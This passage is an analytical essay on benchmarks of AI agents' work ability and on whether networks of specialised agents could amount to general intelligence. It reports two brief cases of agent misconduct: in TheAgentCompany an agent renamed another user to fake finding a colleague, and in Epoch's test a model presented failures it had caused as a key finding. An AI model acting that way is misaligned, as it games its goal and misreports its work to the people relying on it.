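A time horizon measures task difficulty and has little to do with how long the agent runs, since agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count work as long merely because there is a lot of it. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A long horizon is therefore evidence about how far an agent can get with work that is hard to divide, not about how much many agents working in parallel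 can do.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them.

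Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimated horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell less, from 109 days to 89. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler, later reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). But if those human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one professional ordinarily differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 hours to 62.

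Long tasks are also scarce, so measurements at the top of the scale are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The harder tasks it added by November help, but they make comparisons with the one-hour figure from 2025 less exact.

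### What a 50% success rate leaves out

An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its work is quick to check, such as when tests show whether a program runs. It is much less useful if someone has to redo the task to check the answer.

The length of task an agent can do reliably may be far shorter than its 50% horizon. If k = 1 in the formula above, a value chosen for easy arithmetic, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Real curves have other slopes, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. METR finds that 80% horizons grow at a similar rate to 50% horizons, and expects the same at higher success rates.

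The average also doesn't show which tasks fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again could help only on the tasks with mixed results, and a user would need a different agent or a person for the ones it always failed.

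METR's human times are for people who know little about the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code may need far less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do that employee's full day of work. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource and very few penalize mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because the trend has closely tracked real improvement in coding, but it does leave out the conditions on his list.

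METR's November update addressed part of this problem by adding tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen to "borderline above the bar" from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

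Records from inside AI companies point to the same gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and, after an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Some of that difference arises because the two estimates are based on different people's working times, and a specialist might need as little as a tenth of the time that a generally skilled programmer does. Even if the full tenfold difference applied, METR's extrapolations would still be about three times as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an October success rate of 46% on research tasks that take humans two to four hours, which is impressive, but these tasks are much shorter than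 27 hours.

### Tests closer to paid work

Several groups have built tests from the products that employers and clients pay for. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of the well-known ones, uses tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, with products such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Other professionals compared each model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At launch in September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December. Both figures are now out of date, since several generations of models have followed.

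A high GDPval score means that a model can produce a good document once someone has worked out what the document is for. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis objects that every GDPval prompt supplies all the necessary details, while gathering those details is a large part of most jobs. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis released its own test, GDPx, which covers eleven fields, places the model in a simulated workplace and allows eight hours per task by default. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly all scored zero in finance and in law. Safety filters lowered some models' results in biology and cybersecurity, so the overall figure doesn't measure ability alone.

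The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing what happens when a client hires a freelancer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. An agent attempts each project in full, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept its work as at least equal to a paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

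When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Import AI (2026) reports 16.1% for July 2026, a score The Decoder attributes to Claude Fable 5. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The best success rate rose about sixfold in nine months, but Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six.

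The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, so they average at least 25 hours each. That is close to METR's latest horizon of 27 hours, the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. The comparison is loose, because the horizon comes from newer models and a few very large projects may raise the average. Still, it suggests that a horizon measured on software doesn't apply to designing a building. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

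*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can work with colleagues, which freelance projects mostly leave out. It simulates a software firm with a code repository, shared files and a chat system, and language models play the other employees. Its 175 tasks include programming, project management, finance and personnel work. The best agent completed 24% of them in the first results and 30% in a 2025 update, both with models that are now long out of date. One failure is still instructive. An agent needed information from a particular colleague but could not find that person on the chat system, so it treated the problem as a matter of getting the right name on the screen and renamed another user.

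Agents are strongest in software. In October 2026 Cognition, which makes a coding agent, released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for the code, would merge it. This is a higher standard than working code, because a maintainer may reject a change that works but is hard to read or duplicates something elsewhere. Automated tests rarely detect those faults. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

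Most definitions of AGI exclude physical work, but many jobs involve some. Language models can now do a little of it. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is a good result for models not built to control robots, but falls in a simulation cause no damage, and a real workplace would require a much higher success rate.

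Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a similar test. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not mean AI could take over a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

### Why a job is more than its tasks

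A payroll clerk enters hours, applies tax rules, issues payments and answers questions. An agent might do all four and still be unable to do the clerk's job. Someone also has to notice that a new overtime agreement has made last month's calculation wrong, decide whether to delay the payments and work out who to tell. None of this appears as a task until somebody realises it needs doing. Lee makes a similar point about real work in general, where tasks are linked, involve other people and have goals that shift along the way.

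Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt per task without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

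The mistakes were largely ones of judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to understand. Both had the technical skill for the work but lacked a sense of when a result looked wrong or a chart contained too much. Newer models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

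Agents can still take over parts of the job. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The people who used to make those charts still have jobs, but their mix of tasks has changed.

Rare cases cause a separate difficulty. Suppose an agent processes 500 insurance claims a month and handles all but ten correctly. If it reliably flags those ten, the insurer needs a specialist for perhaps a day or two each month. If it can't, somebody has to check all 500, and much of the saving disappears. The success rate is 98% either way, but whether the agent can do the job depends on whether it can identify the cases it can't handle, and few benchmarks report this.

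Steps in a job also depend on one another. The economist Michael Kremer analysed this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which takes its name from the rubber seals involved in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One failed part can ruin a product however good the other parts are, so Kremer multiplied the quality of the steps instead of adding it. In a simplified form, a job with n steps produces

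Y = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where V is the value of a flawless result and each q is the quality of one step, from 0 to 1. With ten steps, the results are as follows.

| Quality of the ten steps | Share of full value |
|---|---|
| All at 0.90 | 35% |
| Nine at 0.90, one at 0.99 | 38% |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.90 | 82% |
| All at 0.99 | 90% |

Improving one step from 0.90 to 0.99 adds between three and four percentage points when the other nine steps are mediocre, and eight when they are good. The same advance in AI is therefore worth more the closer a job is to full automation. This fits Hong and colleagues' expectation that economic effects will grow as models cross the human threshold on more tasks. The formula also shows why people can stay essential to a job that is mostly automated. If agents do nine steps perfectly but cannot do the tenth, the result is worth nothing until a person does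 that step.

Kremer's model fits some kinds of work better than others. If a translator makes a bad mistake in one of several unrelated letters, it ruins only that letter. Even when steps depend on each other, a reviewer may catch an error before it spreads, in which case the model's simple multiplication overstates the damage.

### From every known task to general intelligence

Deciding priorities and spotting unusual cases are also tasks that people do, so developers could build agents for them too. On this basis, one can argue that a collection of agents counts as AGI if it can do every cognitive task that people can and can tell which agent a situation calls for, however narrow each agent is. On this argument, anyone who disagrees has to name a cognitive task that the collection can't do, and its builders can then add that task.

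Some evidence suggests that AI can do a widening range of work tasks, as the argument requires. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, drew more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance from experienced workers. They found mostly continuous improvement across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden leaps confined to a few. But they studied only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly address, so the finding can't show that progress is equally broad in other kinds of work.

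Forecasters expect it to be a long time before AI can do every non-physical job. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The forecasts date from April and May 2026, before the releases that prompted September's claims of AGI. The milestone also corresponds to DeepMind's Expert level, whereas most people's idea of AGI is closer to Competent, and a single occupation in which AI lagged would be enough to delay it. The dates are therefore poor estimates of when agents will do most jobs adequately, which could happen much sooner.

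A more basic objection is that the list of tasks keeps growing. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe how automation has removed workers from some tasks while new ones, in which people had the advantage, drew labour back in. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. People could do these new jobs because they could learn, but a collection of agents that could do every task of 1940 and nothing more would have been no use for most of them.

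Job titles exaggerate the point somewhat, because many new occupations combine old abilities in a new way, and an agent with those abilities might need only new instructions. Current models can already handle some novelty. Epoch tested them on Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released this year. They had less knowledge of it than of the original game. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest difficulty. The best human players, by comparison, win about 95%. Astra's result suggests some transfer to a new task, but a sequel is only mildly novel, so the result doesn't show that the same would happen with a new profession.

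Defenders of the coverage argument have a better reply, that building an agent is itself a task. Eric Drexler made this point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes a comprehensive set of AI services that includes developing new ones. When an unfamiliar kind of work appears, a builder agent could collect examples, write tools, train or instruct a specialist agent and test it. The set of agents would never have to be complete if the system could add new ones as fast as new kinds of work appeared.

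This reply answers the objection, but the argument now depends much less on agents for ten thousand familiar tasks than on the one that builds agents for unfamiliar tasks. A builder that worked for any new task would already have most of the generality in question. People can test whether such a builder exists. It would need to recognise that the existing agents are inadequate, decide what good performance on the new task would look like and design a way to measure it. METR tested something close to the last step by asking models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

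A builder agent is much more plausible for work with a ready-made check, such as making a program run faster, because the check can replace judgement. The builder would still have to learn quickly. A new employee often picks up an unfamiliar duty in a few days from a handful of corrections. If the builder needs thousands of examples and a costly training run to produce the same skill, people will keep doing new work until the builder catches up, and by then some of that work will have changed again.

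## How could specialised agents add up to general intelligence?

A builder agent that could master any unfamiliar task would be close to AGI by itself. Some researchers think no part of the system needs to be that capable. In their view, general ability can come from the connections between specialists, an idea that is older than language models.

### Minsky's society and Drexler's services

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed that a mind consists of many small, mindless processes. He called them agents, though most are far simpler than a program like Codex. His running example is a child building a tower of blocks. A process called Builder switches on three others, Begin, Add and End. Add in turn uses Find to locate a block, Get to pick it up and Put to place it. Builder alone only turns other processes on and off, but together with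 all the processes beneath it, it can build towers. Minsky thought intelligence existed only at that combined level.

Marvin Minsky's "society of mind" has no overall manager. If a building process and a wrecking process compete for the same blocks for long, the play process above them weakens, and a rival process such as eating takes over.

*Collaborative Intelligence*, by the investment firm USV, describes multi-agent systems as the AI counterpart of Minsky's theory and suggests they may be the best route to capable agents. Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* (2025) makes a similar comparison with the brain, in which no single neuron is intelligent. Both comparisons are good evidence that an intelligent system can be made of unintelligent parts. But a large language model is also a network of simple units, so neither comparison is a reason to prefer a team of agents to one big model.

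Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* models advanced AI as an industry of services rather than a single mind. In this model, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, each service delivers a particular result, such as a translation or a circuit design, within set limits on time and resources. The whole system is the full range of services on offer, including those that design, train and test new ones. Each service might be superhuman at its job, yet the system would have no single goal or point of view.

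Drexler also separates learning from doing. A person does both, but in his model most of the learning happens during development, and the finished service does the work. The industry can therefore keep gaining skills even if no service can learn anything outside its own job. Development still involves many people, so some of the industry's generality comes from them.

### The patchwork hypothesis

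Tomašev and colleagues, who cite Drexler as a forerunner, start from the uneven abilities of current AI models. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail at a trivial one. If different agents fail at different things, a network could send each task to an agent that can handle it.

Agents can differ even when they use the same model. A scaffold for legal research might force the model to check every citation, which helps with law but hinders writing a poem. When no agent is good enough at a task, a network of agents could break the task down further, restate it or have several agents work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this would let a network get around the limits of any one design, such as a short context window or a missing tool.

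The paper's example of the financial report involves four agents. Suppose the report covers a retailer whose revenue over three years was $100 million, $110 million and $121 million.

| Agent | Job | What it might produce |
|---|---|---|
| A, at the start | Splits the request and assigns the parts | Instructions for B, C and D |
| B | Searches for news and company filings | Three annual reports and an article about the retailer buying a smaller chain |
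| C | Extracts key figures from the filings | Revenue and net income for each year |
| D | Runs code on the figures, with the market news as context | Revenue growth of 10% a year |
| A, at the end | Combines the results | The finished report |

Suppose the smaller chain contributed $11 million of the last year's revenue. Then revenue from the retailer's original shops did not grow that year, so a report that praises steady 10% growth would mislead its readers, even though B found the right documents, C copied the right figures and D did the right arithmetic. Either A or D has to connect the article to the growth rate, which takes some understanding of business that a search tool and a document parser don't provide.

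How much a network can do also depends on how easily its agents can connect. If it takes weeks of engineering to let one company's agent use another's, few will connect, and collective ability will grow slowly. Shared protocols such as MCP and A2A reduce this work. Tomašev and colleagues think early adoption may lower measured productivity while firms reorganise, as happened with electricity, but that a sudden surge could follow if connecting agents took almost no effort. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that thresholds in how well agents coordinate, and not their skills alone, set off economic transformation.

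Software agents have some advantages over human organisations. They can exchange far more information, copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims, and a coordinator can deal with every worker directly instead of through layers of managers. General intelligence might then appear gradually, as agents and connections accumulate, or abruptly, if someone added a better orchestrator to a network that already had the necessary skills.

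All of this remains a hypothesis. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026) that the DeepMind researchers accept that there is no convincing evidence yet of a network with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and that AGI may arrive as a single model.

### Pooling skills and combining them

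The union of a team's skills is everything that at least one member can do. Composition adds the tasks that members can do only by using one another's outputs. The patchwork hypothesis depends on composition, because without it a user only has a list of agents to choose from.

Bullard (2025), in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, proposes coalitional skill games as a way to study which AI systems to group for tasks that none can do alone. In the standard form of such a game, each agent has a set of skills, each task requires a set of skills, and a group can do the task if

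skills required ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

where Sᵢ is the set of skills that agent i has. In other words, every required skill must belong to some member. The model is useful for choosing a team, but it assumes that a group with all the ingredients can put them together.

A team of specialised agents can have abilities that none of its members has. Suppose a museum has a box of handwritten Portuguese letters about a shipwreck, and three narrow agents. One turns handwriting into typed text, one translates typed Portuguese into English, and one calculates the tide at a given port and time. No single agent can put the letters into English, but the transcriber and the translator can do it together, because the transcriber produces the typed text that the translator needs. If the museum also uses the tide calculator, it can check the captain's claim that the ship left at high tide.

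If the tide turns out to have been low, the curator may want to know whether the captain lied. The agents can't answer that, because none of them can judge a witness, and they can't do it by combining transcription, translation and arithmetic. Adding an agent that can judge witnesses might still not be enough. If the captain first wrote a different time and crossed it out, the transcriber may pass on only the corrected text, and the new agent would never see the best evidence.

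Combining agents, then, produces a new ability when the missing skill breaks down into skills the agents already have and each output preserves what later agents need. Very simple parts can sometimes be enough. Engineers can build any digital circuit from copies of one component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. So the narrowness of the agents doesn't by itself rule out a collective AGI. But NAND gates have to be wired together to compute anything, and agents also have to be arranged in a way that works. Twenty agents can form 3.2 million different chains of five if agents can repeat, and nearly all of those chains are useless. The team's ability depends on finding the few that work.

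### A mathematical argument for specialists

*Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove that a system of specialists learns far more efficiently than a monolithic model, a single model that handles every task itself. The argument assumes a world with K kinds of task. Each input is a point in a space of D dimensions, each of which is one way inputs can vary. The inputs for any one task fill only a thin region of that space, with at most d dimensions, where d is much smaller than D. Each task also has its own rule for getting from input to answer.

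The proof begins with what they call the Average Trap. A single model has one set of parameters, θ, for all its tasks, and training chooses the θ with the lowest average error. If task k would be best served by a different setting, θₖ*, the compromise adds an error of roughly

½ Σ αₖ (θ − θₖ*)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ*)

where αₖ is how common the task is and Hₖ measures how sharply its error rises as θ moves away from the best setting. For a simple case, take one parameter and two equally common tasks, with best settings of 0 and 2 and an error equal to the squared distance from the best setting. Training settles on 1, with an error of 1 on both tasks, whereas two specialists would make no error at all.

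A model with a second parameter could avoid this by using one parameter for each task, as long as it could tell the tasks apart. The proof rules this out by assuming that each task has an isolated best setting. Large neural networks usually have many equally good settings for a task, and one of them may suit every task. The next step of the proof assumes a model big enough to fit all its training data, and such a model does not have to compromise between tasks on that data. The comparison also gives each specialist as many parameters as the single model, so the specialists have K times as many in total.

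The next step adds a router, a program that sends each input to one specialist. With N training examples, and leaving out constants, the errors are

single model: N^(−1/D)

routed specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

With D = 20, d = 4 and K = 10, the single model would need 10²⁰ examples to reduce its error to 0.1, and the specialists would need 10⁸. The gap in data grows exponentially with the difference between D and d. Liao and colleagues also say that the specialists' error falls exponentially faster as data increases. This does not follow, because both errors are powers of N, and so is their ratio.

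The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the single model must learn across all D dimensions while each specialist works in only d, even though the inputs lie in the same thin regions for both. Some learners answer each question by copying the most similar example they have seen. If payroll questions and chess positions lie far apart, the closest example to a payroll question will be another payroll question, so such a learner needs no router. Samory Kpotufe proved in 2011 that methods of this kind learn at a rate set by the dimension of the data rather than that of the space around it, and Nakada and Imaizumi (2020) proved a similar result for deep neural networks. Once the single model can exploit the structure too, the specialists' exponential advantage disappears.

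Routing also introduces errors. For a neural-network router, the bound on the error rate grows with √(K/n), where K is the number of specialists and n is the number of examples the router learns from. Going from 10 specialists to 1,000 therefore takes a hundred times as many examples to keep the same bound. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is an ideal number of specialists, beyond which routing mistakes outweigh the gains. This is plausible, but their formula doesn't show it, because both terms of the error as written grow with K, which would make one agent the best choice. Their conclusion requires d to fall quickly as the system divides tasks more finely, which the formula leaves out.

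They also assume at first that tasks have almost nothing in common. In an appendix they relax this with a number γ, the share of each task's structure that all tasks have in common. To reach an error of ε, the specialists' need for data, as a multiple of the single model's, is then

K^d × ε^((1−γ)(D−d))

Liao and colleagues say that specialists keep an exponential advantage for any γ below 1, but this is true only for small enough errors. With the numbers above and γ = 0.9, specialists need about 250 times more data than the single model to reach an error of 0.1, and they need less data only for errors below about 0.003. Heavy overlap seems realistic, since law, accounting and programming all draw on language, arithmetic and planning. LoRA, which Liao and colleagues cite as evidence that specialists are efficient, also suggests heavy overlap. It trains a small addition to a large general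 model, so the resulting specialist owes most of its ability to a generalist.

The last step replaces the router with a directed acyclic graph, a set of agents joined by one-way links that never loop back. The four-agent financial report has this form. Each agent gets a weight according to how much a small change in its output would affect the final result. To find the weight, one multiplies the sensitivities of the links along each path to the end and then adds up the paths. The sum of all the weights, C(G), scales the error of the whole system:

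error ≈ C(G) × (N/K)^(−1/d)

If each of four links in a chain magnifies errors by 1.5, a mistake at the start is about five times as large by the end. If the last link is instead a checker that lets through only a tenth of any error, the mistake shrinks to about a third of its original size. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend putting critics after long chains and votes or checks before critical decisions, which is good advice whether or not the rest of the proof holds.

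The general theorem requires only that C(G) be finite. Nearly any finite graph with finite sensitivities meets that condition, even a badly designed one that magnifies errors a millionfold. The theorem also keeps the unfair comparison between d and D and assumes that someone has already divided the work into subtasks of similar, manageable difficulty.

The mathematics supports using specialists when tasks conflict and a single model is too small to keep them separate. It does not show that AGI requires a system of agents, and it does not cover unfamiliar work, because the list of K tasks is fixed from the start.

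### Intelligence as a social product

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues from history that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit rather than better individual brains. In its account, primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, and language let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then preserved knowledge in institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the wider economy, so in that respect the system was more intelligent than he was.

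On this view, language models are the next step in the sequence because they learn from the written record of human society. Evans and colleagues report debate-like exchanges inside the reasoning of single models, and they expect further progress from societies of agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a subtask and merge the results, and a copy that got stuck could do the same. Such societies would need institutions. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles that different people can fill, and networks of agents could have similar roles.

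*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, says that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more than any one model. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the essay, quotes its remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because the models, memories and tools behind it keep regrouping to suit the situation. The essay locates a network's intelligence in the rules, precedents and feedback of the scaffold. This is Minsky's point about Builder applied to a society of agents. A network could therefore improve without any change to its models, by keeping the procedures that had worked.

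The history supports the theory less than it first appears to. The primate evidence comes from Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which links larger groups to a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. If Dunbar is right, individual brains grew along with social groups, so intelligence rose partly because brains themselves changed. Language and writing extended what people could do without any such change, but those people could already learn, notice mistakes and invent new procedures.

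Programmable Mutter's *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, which Cosma Shalizi co-wrote, agrees that language models contain a great deal of human culture but draws a different conclusion. It borrows Jacques Barzun's distinction between intellect, the stock of recorded knowledge, and the changing human intelligence that produced it, and argues that models have only intellect. The article also acknowledges that agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, so the distinction can't mean that models only repeat what people have written. Its better point is that a culture keeps growing because people absorb what their society knows, use it and add to it. An agent with fixed weights can add a document to a shared library, but later agents gain from it only if they find it and can use it.

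Larger societies aren't always more intelligent. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) points to the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence may not scale, and warns against basing the argument on analogies with human society at all. Evans and colleagues could reply that science has poor institutions and agents could have better ones. They may be right, but reaching general intelligence this way would then also require designing those institutions.

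Their vision also differs from a patchwork AGI made only of software, because they expect billions of people to work in mixed groups with a far larger number of agents. The success of such a society would therefore not show what its agents could do alone.

### The orchestrator objection

All these theories depend on some way to bring the right agents together, and an orchestrator that can do this for any task may need general intelligence itself. In the financial example, A has to know what a good report contains, which parts to ask for, whether each part is adequate and how the parts relate. If A can do the same for a legal dispute, a failed experiment and a family's travel plans, A may be the AGI, with the other agents as its tools. This worry is stronger if a smarter orchestrator could suddenly turn a network into an AGI, because the last missing piece would then be a mind good at dividing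 and judging work.

Routing is much easier than orchestration, because a router only has to classify a request and pick from a known list of specialists, while an orchestrator has to invent the list of subtasks. A fairly simple program might route requests well. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) names dynamic skill routing (choosing tools and subagents as work proceeds) as one of three main bottlenecks in current agent systems, along with managing context and building trustworthy memory.

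One reply is that dividing a job takes less skill than doing it. A building contractor, for example, can manage the construction of a house without knowing how to wire it. But the contractor has general intelligence, and uses it to notice when the electrician and the plumber have both planned to use the same wall, or to come up with another plan when the ground turns out to be wet.

A better reply is that an orchestrator can use trial and error. It doesn't have to foresee the right way to divide the work if it can try fifty ways and keep the one that works. For a program with good tests, this could replace much of the understanding that a human manager would need. It fails where there is no reliable way to check the result, or where each attempt takes months and costs money.

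Orchestration could also be spread across many agents. In the recursive scheme that Evans and colleagues describe, the first agent divides the task only roughly and each copy divides its own part again, so no agent needs to understand the whole plan in detail. The result still depends on the first division, though. If an agent asked to explain falling sales divides the question by region when the cause is a faulty payment page, every copy can do its part well and still not find the cause.

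Tomašev and colleagues go further and suggest that patchwork AGI could appear with no central orchestrator. Agents could find one another in directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack. An agent writing a report on the retailer might buy figures from a data agent, which might pay a document reader for each filing. The report writer would not need any information about the document reader. Prices would show which skills are scarce, and agents that did poor work would lose customers.

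This is the strongest answer to the objection, because real markets do coordinate work that no participant understands as a whole. Markets reduce how much each agent has to know, but a buyer must still recognise that it lacks something, describe what it needs and judge what it receives. The report writer has to suspect that the acquisition distorts the growth rate before it will pay anyone to check. In human markets, people also notice needs that no existing product meets, and start companies to meet them. Software agents could imitate this by offering many new services at random and keeping those that sell, much as evolution keeps useful variations. That might eventually produce broad ability, but it would be an inefficient way to learn a task that a person can learn in an afternoon.

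### Gaps that no specialist fills

Even perfect coordination can't give a network a skill that the whole network lacks and that can't be built from the skills it has. The network in the museum example could trade, vote and reorganise indefinitely without learning to judge a witness.

Proponents can reply that a large network will contain enough kinds of agent to leave few gaps, and that a skill that looks basic may be made up of smaller skills. For example, an agent that can't judge a witness might do reasonably well by listing possible motives, checking each against the letters and comparing the case with known frauds. Drexler's industry could also develop a service for any missing skill, but that reply again depends on the builder agent.

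The number of agents is a poor guide to how many gaps remain, since many specialists are versions of a few base models and are likely to share their weaknesses. This creates a conflict within the patchwork hypothesis. Copies of one model coordinate more easily, one of the advantages Tomašev and colleagues list, but agents must differ to make up for one another's weaknesses. Building the network from unrelated models would leave fewer gaps but make misunderstandings between agents more likely.

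### Would one model be cheaper?

The economic case for a patchwork is that the best general model costs too much for most work. Few businesses will pay for it to sort invoices if a small specialist does the job adequately. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to stay somewhat cheaper even if the price of general models falls sharply, and expect demand for them to create a large, diverse population of agents.

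Transferring work between specialised agents adds to the cost of a job. Suppose a job has six steps, and a specialist charges $0.20 for each while a general model charges $0.30. If each of the five transfers between specialists costs $0.15, because one agent has to explain the situation and the next has to read the explanation, the specialists cost $1.95 in total and the general model costs $1.80. Cutting the cost of a transfer to $0.05 brings the specialists down to $1.45. The economist Ronald Coase used similar reasoning in 1937 to explain why firms employ people instead of buying every task on the market. Better protocols therefore make a network of specialists more competitive, but a single model has the advantage when the work depends on a lot of shared context.

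One model can also contain specialists. In a mixture-of-experts design, a learned gate sends each piece of the input to a few of the many sub-networks inside the model. This provides some of the benefits of specialisation without requiring agents to write to each other. Liao and colleagues treat the success of this design as support for their theory. They add that agents can do more, since they can use tools, work through several steps and connect in any pattern. But a single agent built on a mixture-of-experts model can already use tools and take many steps, so the main difference is the pattern of connections.

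Defenders of the agent economy could answer that such comparisons depend on jobs staying as they are today. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* suggests that the "drop-in worker", an AI that takes over an existing role, may be the wrong picture of what agents are for. Networks of agents might organise work in ways no employer has tried, just as factories changed their layout once each machine could have its own electric motor.

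Cheap specialised agents will probably be common because so much paid work is routine. Their low cost is a good reason to use them for tasks such as sorting invoices, but a much weaker one for the unusual problems that test general intelligence, where a mistake can cost far more than a powerful model. A business could sensibly use a powerful general model to plan the work and handle exceptions, and send everything else to cheaper agents. This multi-agent system would be profitable, but most of its generality would come from the general model.

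## When does a team of agents beat a single agent?

To test whether agents gain anything by working together, researchers can give a team and a single agent the same task and compare the results. Teams often do better, but sometimes only because ten agents did ten times as much computing as one.

### Why the budgets have to match

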